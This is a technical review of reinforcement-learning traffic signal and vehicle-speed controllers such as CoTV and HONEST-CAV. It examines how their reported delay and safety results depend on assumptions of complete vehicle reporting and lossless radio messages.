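# Safety assurance of learned traffic-signal and vehicle-speed controllers when few vehicles communicate and messages fail

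## How signals and vehicles are controlled over a radio link

Traffic signal control shares the space inside an intersection among vehicles and pedestrians whose paths cross. A signal can run on a clock alone or use detectors that register waiting vehicles. With a radio link, a vehicle can also send its position and speed to the signal, and the signal can send its timing back. This kind of exchange, whether between vehicles or with roadside equipment, is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication.

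Some of the programs that use these messages are learned controllers, whose rules are found by a computer through trial and error, usually in a traffic simulator, rather than written by a person. A learned controller may set the signal, the speed of vehicles, or both. In the simulator, every vehicle can report and every message can arrive immediately, but on a street many vehicles have no radio, and messages come late or not at all. Traffic may then become slower, more dangerous, or both, and evidence about one effect is not enough to determine the other.

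### Signal timing

The basic unit of signal timing is the phase, a set of traffic movements that receive green together, such as the through traffic in both directions on a main road. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes the usual settings in its *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, which a second edition has since replaced.

Minimum green is the shortest green a phase may have. It gives drivers time to react and start moving, and where there is no pedestrian push button, it may also need to be long enough for a pedestrian to cross. FHWA lists 10 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on a fast main road and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A minimum that is too long wastes time at the intersection, while one that is too short surprises drivers and raises the risk of rear-end crashes.

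After green comes yellow, which warns drivers that their turn is ending. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Vehicle Change and Clearance Intervals* (2024) use a common formula for its length:

Y = t + 1.47V / (2a + 64.4g)

Y is the yellow time in seconds, t the driver's reaction time (1 second), V the approach speed in miles per hour, a the braking rate (10 feet per second squared) and g the slope of the road, positive uphill. The factor 1.47 converts miles per hour to feet per second. On a level road at 45 mph, the yellow lasts about 4.3 seconds. A driver too far away to reach the intersection in that time has room to stop.

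A red clearance interval usually follows, during which the old phase has turned red but the next has not yet turned green. Many engineers call it all-red, although it belongs to one phase only and other phases may still be green. It lasts as long as a vehicle needs to cross, which is the width of the intersection plus the length of the vehicle, divided by the vehicle's speed. A 20-foot car at 45 mph needs 1.4 seconds to cross a 70-foot intersection. Colorado requires at least one second, but FHWA treats the interval as optional and reports no consensus on its use. Some studies found far fewer right-angle crashes after engineers introduced it, but a long-term study for Minnesota's transport department found that the improvement lasted about a year. The Colorado Department of Transportation cites research that found 8 to 14% fewer crashes after yellow and red clearance were retimed together.

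These intervals reduce capacity, since every second of clearance takes a second of green from another movement. They also delay any controller's response. In the example above, the new green starts 5.7 seconds after the decision to switch, however fast the radio is.

Types of signal control differ in how they choose the length and order of the greens. Fixed-time control follows a plan engineers drew up from past traffic counts, with different plans for different times of day. Actuated control uses vehicle detectors to decide whether to extend or end a green. The green ends if no vehicle arrives within a set gap, or at a maximum length if vehicles keep coming while others wait. Adaptive systems such as SCATS and SCOOT use detector data and a model of traffic flow to keep adjusting the length of the whole cycle, the share of it that each phase gets, and the lag between greens at neighbouring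 intersections.

### How a controller learns to run one signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results, and making high-scoring actions more likely. A single traffic signal where two roads cross is enough to show the parts of this process.

The state is the information the controller has when it acts. It consists of the number of vehicles in each lane, which phase is green and how long it has been green. In the simplest version, the action is to keep the current green or switch. The reward is a number that rises as delay falls. Suppose one car is using the east-west green while eight wait on the north-south road. Switching stops the one car and loses several seconds to yellow and red clearance, but lets the other eight move. Whether switching reduces total delay depends on how many more vehicles are about to arrive from either side, and the controller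 learns when to switch from thousands of such situations.

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, built a fuller version. Their controller picks the next pair of compatible phases out of eight possible pairs. Fixed logic rules out any choice that would break a minimum green, cut a clearance interval short or let conflicting movements run together, so training never has to discover these limits. The reward at each step is

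r = −Σ d / 300

where d is the delay of one vehicle in seconds and the sum runs over all vehicles on the approaches. Three vehicles with delays of 30, 60 and 60 seconds give a reward of −0.5. The formula has no term for hard braking or near-collisions. Whatever safety this controller has comes from the fixed logic around it and from the way drivers respond to its signals.

Training uses two neural networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, and the actor assigns a probability to each action. After an action, the training program adds the reward received to the critic's estimate for the new state, which is multiplied by 0.99 so that later rewards count slightly less. If the total is higher than the critic's estimate for the old state, the program raises the actor's probability for that action, and if it is lower, the program reduces it. The method, proximal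 policy optimization, keeps training stable by using an objective that does not improve further when a probability shifts by more than 20% in one update.

The learning program cannot be trained on a real street because its early attempts would be terrible. It is trained instead in a microscopic traffic simulator, which moves each vehicle individually, step by step, according to rules for following the car ahead. Kwesiga and colleagues used SUMO, which is common in research; others use commercial packages such as VISSIM and Aimsun. The learning program reads the traffic state from SUMO and sets the signal through an interface called TraCI. Training ran for 5,000 episodes of one simulated hour each, or about seven months of continuous traffic at one intersection. That intersection was hypothetical, had no right turns and used SUMO's default driver behaviour.

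Kwesiga and colleagues tested a trained signal controller on the traffic pattern used in its training, and average delay was 11 to 32% lower than under well-tuned actuated control, depending on the movement. When they tested a controller on a pattern very different from the one it was trained on, vehicles in the main eastbound movements waited longer than under actuated control. Training on three patterns removed most of this weakness. Vehicles making some left turns used by only 60 vehicles an hour still waited slightly longer, because a reward based on total delay gives little weight to a nearly empty lane.

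The vehicle counts in these experiments were perfect. Kwesiga and colleagues assumed that connected vehicles or video cameras would supply them, and left imperfect data and sensor failures to future work. *Environmental and Safety Impacts of Vehicle-to-Everything Enabled Applications* (Du, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the research on connected vehicles and found that most of it assumed messages arrive instantly and are never lost. These assumptions are easy to make in a simulator, because it holds the exact position of every vehicle in memory and a radio fault occurs only if a researcher programs one in.

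### One message round the loop

On the street, the same information has to be sent over a radio link. A car approaching an intersection at 45 mph covers about 20 metres per second.

The car first measures its speed and, by satellite, its position. If it has a radio, it broadcasts both in a Basic Safety Message, along with its heading and acceleration. According to a US government data catalogue's entry for the *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal Systems Basic Safety Message*, vehicles usually send about ten of these a second, so the car moves two metres between messages. The first fault is that a car without a radio sends nothing. A controller with no other detectors has no record of that car, and cannot tell a lane full of such cars from an empty one. An ordinary detector tends to fail in the opposite direction. According to FHWA, it normally fails by placing a continuous call for service,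 which gives the phase its maximum green every cycle. This wastes time, but drivers on that approach still get a green.

The message then travels by radio to a roadside unit, a radio fixed near the signal, and may be lost on the way. One loss matters little because the next message follows a tenth of a second later, but after several losses in a row the car disappears from the controller's record or stays there at an old position. The channel may also be full. Du and colleagues point out that bandwidth is limited and that congestion is worst at peak times, when the most data needs to be sent. Fitting more vehicles with radios therefore lets the controller detect more of them but makes congestion worse. At ten messages a second each, 200 vehicles within range send 2,000 messages a second.

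The roadside unit forwards what it receives to the signal controller. In the US design, described in the Connected Intersections Program's *Connected Intersection Guidance Document* (2022), additional software may sit between the two and process the vehicles' messages. The receiver also checks each message's digital signature to confirm that it comes from a trusted device. Every stage can add latency, the time from a measurement to its use at the other end of the link. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, one second of latency means it is 20 metres past the position the controller has for it.

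If the controller chooses to switch the signal, the signal must still complete the minimum green, the yellow and any red clearance. If the data arrives late, the controller bases its choice on the traffic of a moment earlier. The command can also reach the signal late, which is a separate delay with its own effects.

A signal phase and timing (SPaT) message carries the signal's new state to vehicles. According to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a joint programme of US road agencies, the signal controller produces the timing data, software converts them into a standard format, and the roadside unit broadcasts the result, most often ten times a second. Utah's transport department uses radios in the 5.9 GHz band for these broadcasts (Utah DOT, 2025). The roadside unit also sends corrections for satellite positioning and a map of the lanes, which a vehicle needs to match a signal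 to its own lane.

A SPaT message gives the current state of each signal and the best estimate of when it will change. The estimate is a clock time rather than a countdown, so latency does less harm. "Green ends at 8:15:07" is still correct if it arrives half a second late, unlike "green ends in four seconds." This helps only if the signal plan stays the same. Under actuated control, the end of green depends on vehicles that have not arrived yet, and the message may at first contain only the earliest possible end, when the minimum green expires. A learned controller that makes a new choice every few seconds creates the same problem unless its designers make it commit in advance.

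The message can also briefly differ from what the lamps show. To measure the time difference, the Connected Intersections Program suggests filming the signal with a high-resolution camera and comparing when the lamp changes with when the change appears on a screen that displays data from a vehicle's radio.

Finally, the approaching car uses the message to choose its speed. Suppose the car is 200 metres away, the light is red and green is due in 14 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car would arrive after 10 seconds and have to stop. At 14 metres per second, about 31 mph, it would arrive just after the change and pass through without stopping. Either the driver follows advice on a display or a computer sets the speed. If a SPaT message is lost, the car gets no new advice, and if the message is wrong, the light may not be green when the car arrives. The car's next broadcast reports its response,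 which starts the loop again.

### Slower, or more dangerous

A fault in this loop can slow traffic. The wrong road may get a green light, queues may grow, and vehicles may stop when they could have kept moving. Researchers measure this effect as delay, travel time or queue length.

A fault can also put people at risk. Researchers measure this risk by counting vehicles that enter on red, instances of hard braking, and conflicts, which are situations in which two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed. Conflicts serve as a surrogate safety measure because crashes are too rare to count in most studies. The usual measure of a conflict is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and path. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 metres per second, has a TTC of three seconds.

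The kind of harm a fault causes depends partly on whether it affects messages from vehicles or messages to them. Missing reports from vehicles mostly lead to badly timed greens. The first result is delay, as long as fixed rules still enforce the yellow and red clearance and a conflict monitor in the signal cabinet guards against conflicting greens. Safety may also suffer if poor data makes the controller switch more often, because each yellow forces some drivers to choose between braking and going on. A wrong SPaT message is more directly dangerous because it affects the speed of a moving vehicle. If the green ends earlier than the message indicated, a car that held its speed to catch it has to brake hard or enter on red.

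A controller could cut average delay and increase hard braking in the same run, and that run would look like a success in a study that reported only average delay.

### Reporting share and controlled share

Papers use the term "penetration rate" for two measures of how many vehicles take part. The reporting share is the fraction of vehicles whose position and speed reach the controller by radio. The controlled share is the fraction whose speed the learned controller sets. A connected vehicle counts towards the reporting share even if a person drives it, but only a connected and automated vehicle (CAV), whose speed a computer controls, can count towards the controlled share.

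A penetration rate of 75% can describe two lanes with different shares of controlled vehicles. For example, a lane might hold one car with no radio, two human-driven cars with radios, and one CAV that takes its speed from the learned controller. If all messages arrive, three of the four cars report and one is controlled, so the reporting share is 75% and the controlled share is 25%. If another human-driven connected car replaces the CAV, the reporting share stays at 75% but the controlled share drops to zero.

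The review by Du and colleagues has examples of each use. In one simulation of Toronto, the rate was the share of connected vehicles, which used the data to choose faster routes. At 50%, travel time on some corridors fell by up to 58%. In a simulation of Los Angeles, the rate was the share of CAVs, whose speed the system could set directly. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts vehicles that exchange information and the second counts vehicles that a computer drives.

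The order of the cars also matters. If the CAV is at the front of the lane, the other three cars have to follow at its speed, so controlling 25% of the cars is enough to set the speed of all four. The controller sets only the CAV's own speed if the CAV is at the back.

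## Two learned controllers that steer signals and vehicles together

The car at the front of a lane sets the speed of the cars behind it, so a controller can influence a whole queue by controlling one vehicle. CoTV, a learned controller for both signals and vehicle speeds, depends on this effect. Guo, Cheng and Wang (2022) tested it in simulation and measured travel time and near-collisions. In *HONEST-CAV*, each signal instead commits to a plan for a whole cycle so that vehicles can prepare for it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured speed, fuel and idling, but not near-collisions.

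### How CoTV works

Guo and colleagues trained two kinds of reinforcement-learning agents (programs that choose actions). One kind runs a signal and the other sets a CAV's acceleration. All signal agents share one set of learned rules and all vehicle agents share another, so training at one intersection also improves control at the rest. Both kinds learn by proximal policy optimization, the method Kwesiga and colleagues used for a single signal.

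Every second, the signal agent either keeps the current phase or moves to the next one in a fixed order. Its state has three parts: the current phase, the number of vehicles on each road into and out of the intersection, and the position, speed and acceleration of the closest vehicle on each incoming road. The reward is

r = −(N_in − N_out) / c

where N_in and N_out are the numbers of vehicles on the incoming and outgoing roads, and c is the number that would fit on the longest road in the network. If each car takes up 7.5 metres, including the gap to the next car, a 300-metre road holds 40. With 12 cars on the incoming roads and 4 on the outgoing ones, the reward is −0.2. Each car that crosses the intersection leaves the first count and joins the second, so the reward rises. Many other designs use queue length instead, but Guo and colleagues found it too unstable at one-second steps. Their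 description includes no minimum green, so on a street, fixed logic would have to stop the agent from ending a green after a second or two.

The vehicle agent chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 metres per second squared. Its state consists of the CAV's own speed and acceleration, those of the car directly ahead, the distances to that car and to the intersection, and the current phase of the signal. It receives the colour of the light but not the time until the light changes. The reward is

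r = −Σ(v* − v) / (n · v*) − √(Σ(a / a*)²) / n

where the sums run over the n vehicles on the same road, v and a are each vehicle's speed and acceleration, v* is the speed limit and a* is the maximum acceleration. The first term penalizes slow traffic and the second penalizes sharp acceleration. Braking counts as zero in the second term.

Suppose two cars are on a road with a limit of 15 metres per second, and a* is 9. One car travels steadily at the limit, while the other is at 9 metres per second and accelerating at 2.7. The first term is −0.2 and the second is −0.15, so the reward is −0.35. If the slower car were braking at 2.7 instead, the second term would be zero and the reward would be −0.2. Hard braking therefore carries no immediate penalty and lowers the reward only later, because it slows traffic. Neither agent's reward includes the gap between cars, so any improvement in safety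 is a by-product of smoother traffic.

The agents share their observations but not their planned actions. Guo and colleagues argue that sharing observations is enough because the two kinds of agent have complementary goals. Leaving out planned actions also keeps training manageable, since the number of possible combined actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

For the same reason, the signal selects only the nearest CAV on each incoming road. That car can gather the vehicles behind it into a platoon, a closely spaced group that crosses the intersection together. Guo and colleagues also trained a version that controlled every CAV. Compared with that version, controlling only the nearest one cut training time by 39 to 50% and gave slightly shorter travel times. They also report slightly better safety, but near-collisions fell only on a road network in Dublin, from 288 to 217.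 On the two simpler networks, near-collisions rose from 13 to 35 and from 108 to 153, so controlling fewer cars lost part of CoTV's safety gain there.

### CoTV's results

Training took 2,700 simulated episodes of 12 minutes each, or about 22 days of traffic. Guo and colleagues then tested CoTV in SUMO on three networks. The first was a single intersection with 300-metre roads and 70 vehicles, and the second was a row of six such intersections with 240 vehicles. No vehicle turned in either network. The third reproduced six signalized intersections on a regional road in south Dublin, including one where five roads meet, with 275 vehicles based on traffic data from 10 a.m.

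The comparison included fixed signals with human drivers, a learned signal controller called PressLight, and a learned speed controller called FlowCAV, all on the same roads. FlowCAV controlled one leading CAV on each road while the signals stayed fixed. SUMO recorded a conflict whenever a car's TTC to the car ahead fell below three seconds, so the count omits crossing conflicts and cars that enter on red. Each figure is an average of eight episodes.

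| Controller | Travel time, one intersection (s) | Travel time, row of six (s) | Travel time, Dublin (s) | Conflicts, one intersection | Conflicts, row of six | Conflicts, Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signals, human drivers | 59.8 | 92.8 | 60.9 | 407 | 1,977 | 1,217 |
| FlowCAV (speeds only) | 89.3 | 162.5 | 61.5 | 677 | 3,792 | 497 |
| PressLight (signals only) | 51.4 | 79.9 | 47.3 | 70 | 1,633 | 1,219 |
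| CoTV (both) | 48.3 | 65.2 | 43.0 | 35 | 153 | 217 |

Compared with fixed signals, CoTV cut travel time by 19 to 30% and conflicts by 82 to 92%. The travel-time reduction probably overstates the benefit of learning, because the fixed plan on the two artificial networks used SUMO's default of 40 seconds of green for each direction and was not tuned to the light traffic. CoTV's travel times were 6, 18 and 9% shorter than those of PressLight, which also responds to traffic. This difference does not isolate the effect of controlling vehicles, because PressLight uses a different learning method and reward.

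Speed control alone increased travel times on all three networks, by 75% on the row of six. A leading car that slows for a signal delays the cars behind it, and a fixed signal cannot adapt to the new pattern of arrivals.

In Dublin, PressLight cut travel time by 22% but left the number of conflicts almost unchanged. FlowCAV cut conflicts by 59% and increased travel time by 1%. On the artificial networks, FlowCAV increased both travel time and conflicts.

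Guo and colleagues also varied the proportion of CAVs. Travel time tended to fall as the proportion rose, and even the longest travel time was shorter than with fixed signals or PressLight. They say other measures gave similar results, but omit the figures to save space. The missing conflict counts matter most when CAVs are rare, because Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which conflicts in urban traffic increased when CAVs made up less than 10% of vehicles. The published conflict counts do not show whether CoTV avoids this increase.

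### How HONEST-CAV works

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of California, Riverside, and Toyota, split the control of signals and vehicles into two layers. The upper layer sets the signals to keep traffic moving across the network. The lower layer plans each CAV's speed to save energy, based on when the vehicle can expect a green light.

The signal agent makes one decision per cycle, based on 144 numbers. These come from four measurements for each of 12 lanes: traffic density, average speed, queue length and the proportion of CAVs. Each measurement is averaged over the past cycle in three ways, with more weight on the start, more weight on the end and equal weight throughout.

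The agent's output is a change to the cycle length and a share of green time for each of four phases. All intersections use the same cycle length, the average of their agents' choices, which must lie between 30 and 150 seconds. The green for a phase is

green = t_min + share × (t_cycle − 4 · t_switch − 4 · t_min)

where t_min is the minimum green, t_switch is the interval between greens, and the four shares add up to 1. Suppose the cycle is 90 seconds, the interval is 3 and the minimum green is 4. After the fixed parts, 62 seconds remain to divide, and a phase with a share of one half gets 35 seconds of green. The formula guarantees a minimum green whatever the neural network's output. However, a 30-second cycle leaves only 7.5 seconds per phase for the minimum green and the interval together. That is less than FHWA's typical minimum green for through traffic on a fast main road, so such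 a road would need a higher lower limit on the cycle.

The reward is the total number of vehicles that pass each intersection minus 12 times the queue length, averaged over the cycle. All the agents share this reward, so an agent can't increase it by moving its queue to the next intersection. They learn by multi-agent soft actor-critic, which also rewards some randomness in the choice of action so that the agents keep trying alternatives. Each agent's critic estimates the value of that agent's action, and the method uses the sum of these estimates as the value for the whole network.

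Vehicle speeds come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy the answers of a slower but better method. The slower method represents each possible position and speed of a car as a point in a graph, assigns an energy use to every step between points, and searches for the path to the intersection that uses the least energy. This takes too long to run for many cars on the road, so researchers trained a faster model on its solutions. The planner's inputs are the car's speed, its distance from the signal, and the earliest and latest times at which it can cross. They don't include the car ahead, so some other part of the vehicle has to keep a safe distance.

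### Announcing a signal plan before it exists

The speed planner needs the signal's upcoming green times. With fixed-time control, the signal can broadcast them well in advance. In HONEST-CAV, only the current cycle is settled. The agent chooses the next one at the end of the current cycle, using averages that include traffic yet to arrive. The choice also depends on the other intersections, because they all share one cycle length. CAVs make the next green even harder to predict, because their response to a predicted green changes the queues that determine the actual green.

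Zhang and colleagues estimate the next plan by running the trained agent early, on the data collected so far. Near the start of a cycle there is little data, so they blend this prediction with signal timings recorded in the past:

announced = (1 − β) × recorded + β × predicted

Here β is the fraction of the current cycle that has passed, and the result is rounded down. Suppose past greens for a phase lasted 30 seconds, and the agent's output would give 22 seconds throughout the current cycle. The announced green is 28 seconds a quarter of the way through the cycle, 26 halfway through, and 22 at the end. A car that planned its approach early must revise its speed even though the agent's prediction hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues report the system's effect on traffic, but not how far the announced greens were from the actual ones.

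Actuated signals pose a similar problem, but their written rules make them easier to predict. Burov, Arcak and Kurzhanskiy (2021), in *Speed Advisory System Using Real-Time Actuated Traffic Light Phase Length Prediction*, used detectors further up the road to predict whether each connected vehicle would get through on the current green. Their predictions were 95% accurate in simulation, and speed advice based on them cut fuel use by up to 30%.

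Another option is to limit how often the signal can change. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Combine Green Light Optimised Speed Advisory*, Paine (2025) trained a controller for a single intersection that picks a phase and holds it for 10 seconds, with three seconds of yellow before each change of phase. Vehicles therefore get reliable timing for one phase ahead, and the signal can still respond to traffic several times a minute. But vehicles can plan only a short way ahead. At the 30 mph limit in Paine's simulation, a car covers only 134 metres in 10 seconds, and Paine cites research that puts the best distance for starting speed advice at about 300 metres.

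CoTV's vehicle agents receive only the current signal phase, so no announcement of future changes can turn out wrong. They have to learn from experience how a green phase usually progresses, and the signal can still change one second later.

### HONEST-CAV's results

Zhang and colleagues tested the system in SUMO on a network of 16 intersections in Hangzhou, with traffic volumes calibrated to the real city. They compared it with a fixed plan calculated by Webster's method, a 1958 formula that minimizes delay at each intersection for a given volume of traffic. This is a stronger baseline than a simulator's default timing, but the plan cannot respond to traffic or coordinate neighbouring signals. Kwesiga and colleagues compared their system with well-tuned actuated control, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues did.

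The proportion of CAVs changed at random between training episodes. The researchers then ran 50 tests with proportions from 10% to 90% and grouped the results. The second row of the table comes from a separate experiment with learned signals and ordinary drivers.

| Control and proportion of CAVs | Average speed (m/s) | Idling per vehicle (s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Webster plan | 8.21 | 49.8 | 11.71 |
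| Learned signals, no speed planning | 8.72 | 36.3 | 10.99 |
| HONEST-CAV, 10–30% | 8.80 | 32.1 | 10.79 |
| HONEST-CAV, 30–50% | 8.86 | 28.2 | 10.59 |
| HONEST-CAV, 50–70% | 8.92 | 24.6 | 10.41 |
| HONEST-CAV, 70–90% | 8.96 | 21.2 | 10.23 |

Most of the gain in average speed came from the learned signals, which raised it by 6% on their own. The highest proportion of CAVs brought the total gain to 9%. Speed planning had a larger effect on idling, which fell by a third between the lowest and highest proportions of CAVs. The cars reached the intersection at about the same time as before, but spent more of the journey moving slowly instead of standing still.

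With the shared reward, idling fell by 27% compared with the Webster plan, but it fell by only 6% when each signal learned from its own reward alone.

Adding speed planning lowered the signal agents' reward, although speed, idling and fuel use all improved. Zhang and colleagues explain that smoother traffic increased the measured queue occupancy and let fewer vehicles through per cycle, both of which the reward penalizes. The reward was therefore a poor measure of the combined system's benefit, and it would be an even poorer measure of safety, which it does not include. A long line of slow-moving cars might have fewer conflicts than a standing queue, or more if human drivers close up behind a CAV that slows for no visible reason. The Hangzhou tests did not count conflicts or hard braking, so they do not show which is the case.

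### What the penetration sweeps varied

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that every vehicle has a radio and that no message is lost or late. When they reduced the proportion of CAVs, every vehicle still reported its position, so only the share of vehicles that CoTV could control changed. CoTV controlled a smaller share than the CAV percentages suggest, because it controls at most one car on each incoming road at a time. If all ten cars approaching on a road are CAVs, it controls one of them.

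A lower reporting share would affect both agents. If 30% of cars had radios, the counts in the signal agent's state would on average show three cars on a road with ten. The vehicle agent also needs the speed and acceleration of the car ahead, which the CAV would have to measure with its own sensors if that car had no radio.

Roadside units in each lane give HONEST-CAV's signal agent the density, speed and queue length for all vehicles, including those driven by people. This requires either a radio in every car or additional sensors such as cameras or radar. In the tests, the quality of this information did not depend on the proportion of CAVs, so the results for 10 to 30% CAVs describe a street with few automated cars but complete traffic data. This is a much easier setting than one where few cars transmit data.

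Zhang and colleagues also did not introduce message loss or delay. Their signals might tolerate some of it, because a plan based on averages over a whole cycle depends little on any single message. CoTV has less protection against lost or late messages because it chooses a new action every second from the latest positions and speeds, though neither team tested this.

Guo and colleagues planned to include vehicles without radios, and then to make CoTV resilient to latency, packet loss and limited bandwidth, although they estimate that its messages need less than 100 kilobits per second. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published a follow-up on either problem.

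### Other joint controllers

Newer systems divide the work differently. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023) train signals and vehicle platoons together, using a method designed for agents with different capabilities. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls traffic with signals at some intersections and with learned vehicle control at the others. In *TrafficSimAgent* (2025), language models act as the signals and vehicles in a simulation. Each signal bases its timing on queues, surrounding traffic and the intentions of approaching vehicles, which is more information than a Basic Safety Message contains.

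Some work on signals and lanes also makes optimistic assumptions about communication. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) describes CAVs as responding to control signals within milliseconds. The vehicle's own computer may respond that quickly, but a command from the roadside must first travel over the radio link.

Paine's controller is closer to today's traffic, because it gives speed advice to human drivers instead of controlling cars. It still receives the number of vehicles in every lane, including those without a radio, and it assumes that drivers who get advice follow it exactly. Its penetration rate is the share of drivers who receive and follow advice.

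The reward went through several versions. An early one penalized queuing vehicles, and the controller learned to change phase often enough to keep the queue creeping forward. The cars moved too fast to count as queuing but still made little progress. In other early tests, the controller permanently closed one or more routes. Paine added a large penalty for 40 stopped cars in a lane, and rejected the vast majority of trained controllers during tuning because their decisions were visibly flawed, with some serving the same approach over and over.

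At 55% of the intersection's capacity, the controller trained with all drivers following advice cut waiting time by 30% compared with one trained without advice. At 70% of capacity, waiting times tended to rise with the share of advised drivers, because queues blocked these drivers' approach and the 10-second horizon was too short to avoid the queues. A revised version for a main road in Southampton gave benefits at up to 75% of capacity.

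Paine also tested the controllers after changing the share of advised drivers from that used in training. On the single intersection at 55% of capacity, controllers trained with 10% or fewer of drivers advised performed worse as more drivers received advice. They had learned to clear existing queues first and did not hold a green for an approaching car that had adjusted its speed to arrive during that green. Controllers trained with at least 20% advised performed better with more advised drivers and worse with fewer.

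Paine recommends retraining when the share changes significantly, or adding the current share to the controller's inputs. HONEST-CAV takes the share of CAVs as an input and varies it during training, which may help explain why its results improved steadily across the whole range. Paine measured waiting, stops and speed, so the effect on conflicts of a mismatch between the training share and the actual share remains unknown.

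## When only some vehicles report or can be controlled

The tests of CoTV and HONEST-CAV gave the signals complete traffic data, no matter how few cars were automated. If only one car in five has a radio, a signal without other sensors has to estimate every queue from that fifth of the traffic. The lack of information caused by a low reporting share is a separate problem from having few vehicles to control, and each has its own evidence.

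### What a sample of vehicles reveals

If ten vehicles are waiting at a red light and each independently has a radio with probability p, the chance that none of them reports is (1 − p)^10. When 20% of vehicles have radios, this chance is 11%, so a controller that relies on radio alone cannot distinguish about one such queue in nine from an empty lane.

If some vehicles do report, the controller can scale the count up by dividing it by p. At a 20% share, two reports give an estimate of ten vehicles, one gives five and four give twenty. The number of reports from a queue of n vehicles has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p), so the typical error of the scaled estimate, as a fraction of the true queue, is

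error = √((1 − p) / (np))

| Reporting share | Chance that none of ten vehicles reports | Typical error, queue of 10 | Typical error, queue of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 138% | 69% |
| 10% | 35% | 95% | 47% |
| 20% | 11% | 63% | 32% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 39% | 19% |

The error falls as the queue grows, so a share of vehicles with radios that gives a usable estimate on a busy road can be too small on a quiet one. On a side road with 60 vehicles an hour and a 20% share, a vehicle with a radio arrives every five minutes on average. If the signal responded only to reports, a driver without a radio could wait that long for a green light.

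The calculation also requires p, which cannot be calculated from the reports alone. If the controller uses a share of 20% when the true share is 10%, its estimates will on average be half the true queue.

Positions carry more information than counts. A stopped car that reports from 60 metres behind the stop line probably has about eight cars ahead of it, with or without radios, but its position gives no information about the cars behind. If a controller takes the last reporting car as the end of the queue, it would measure a ten-car queue as 6.4 cars on average when 20% of cars report, and as 8.5 when 40% do. Any error is an underestimate, but the typical error at 20% is 49%, which is smaller than that of the scaled count.

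### Acting on incomplete data

In reinforcement learning, the state covers every vehicle, but the controller receives only an observation of part of it. This partial observability means that different states can produce the same observation, as with an empty lane and a lane of cars without radios. A controller that uses only the latest observation has to treat the two lanes alike, even when they need different actions.

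Memory helps a controller tell them apart. If a lane has had a red light for 40 seconds at a time of day when 300 vehicles an hour usually arrive, about three are probably waiting even if none has reported. Some designs therefore include a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier observations into the next decision. *CVLight* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes one such controller, by Wu and colleagues, that performed better than the same design without the recurrent layer when at least 20% of vehicles reported.

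The inputs to CVLight, the controller that Mo and colleagues built, include two quantities that build up over time: how long the current phase has been green, and the average delay so far of the reporting cars in each lane. CVLight uses these instead of a recurrent layer. A 50-second delay for even one reporting car is good evidence of a standing queue, because cars without radios have probably stopped around it.

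Its training method also compensates for missing reports. An actor and a critic learn together, as in Kwesiga and colleagues' controller, but they receive different data. During training, the actor chooses the phase using only the reports, while the critic scores those choices using the simulator's data on every vehicle, so the actor learns from scores that account for vehicles that don't report. On the street, the actor runs without the critic.

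Mo and colleagues compared this method with a version whose critic also received only reports. They simulated a grid of four intersections with 10% of vehicles reporting. With a minimum green of seven seconds, average delay was 4.53 seconds with the original method and 4.58 seconds with the reports-only critic, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between their 96 test runs. With a minimum green of five seconds, which let the signals switch more often, the delays were 8.27 and 10.8 seconds, so the original method helped much more.

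In the five-second case, Mo and colleagues attribute the extra delay to needless switching when no cars report. Each extra yellow also adds to the risk of hard braking. They measured delay but not conflicts, so the size of that risk is unknown. Their simulated yellow lasted only one second, so the switching would add more delay with a realistic yellow.

### How many reports are enough

In an early test from Carnegie Mellon University, Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues trained a controller for one simulated intersection whose approaches carried between 72 and 360 vehicles an hour (*Using Reinforcement Learning with Partial Vehicle Detection for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, 2018). At each step, the controller either kept the current phase or moved to the next, within fixed limits on phase length. The reward counted the lost speed of every vehicle, including those without radios.

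Waiting times fell as the share of vehicles reporting rose, and about 80% of the total benefit was reached once 20% of vehicles reported. The comparison was with a fixed plan that gave each phase 24 seconds of green. That is a weak baseline for roads whose traffic differs fivefold, so how the benefit changes with the reporting share is more informative than its size.

The shape also depended on how busy the roads were. With 1,800 vehicles an hour in each lane, waiting time hardly changed with the reporting share, because even a small sample of heavy traffic gives a fair estimate of the flow. With 72 vehicles an hour in each lane, cars arrived one at a time, and the signal could turn green in response to a car only if that car reported.

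In a simulated day of traffic, the controller performed almost as well with 20% of vehicles reporting as with 100% between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. Full reporting was clearly better only at night.

The 20% and 40% thresholds, which seem to summarize this literature, come from Ducrocq and Farhi (2021), *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection*. They simulated a single intersection in three layouts. Their controller divides each lane into eight-metre cells, records which cells contain a reporting car and the car's speed, and processes the result like an image. Each simulated hour of training used random traffic volumes and a random share of reporting cars between 0 and 100%. They tested the controller for 1,000 simulated hours on each layout.

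When fewer than 10% of vehicles reported, total delay was 50 to 80% higher than with full reporting. It was roughly 20 to 40% higher when between 10 and 40% reported, and less than 20% higher above that. Ducrocq and Farhi call control "acceptable" from 20% reporting and "optimal" from 40%. "Optimal" is generous, since delay could still be nearly 20% higher than with full reporting.

The first label is based on the shape of the curve and on watching the simulation. Ducrocq and Farhi compared their controller with two rule-based controllers only when every vehicle reported, so 20% is not a measured break-even point against either rule-based controller.

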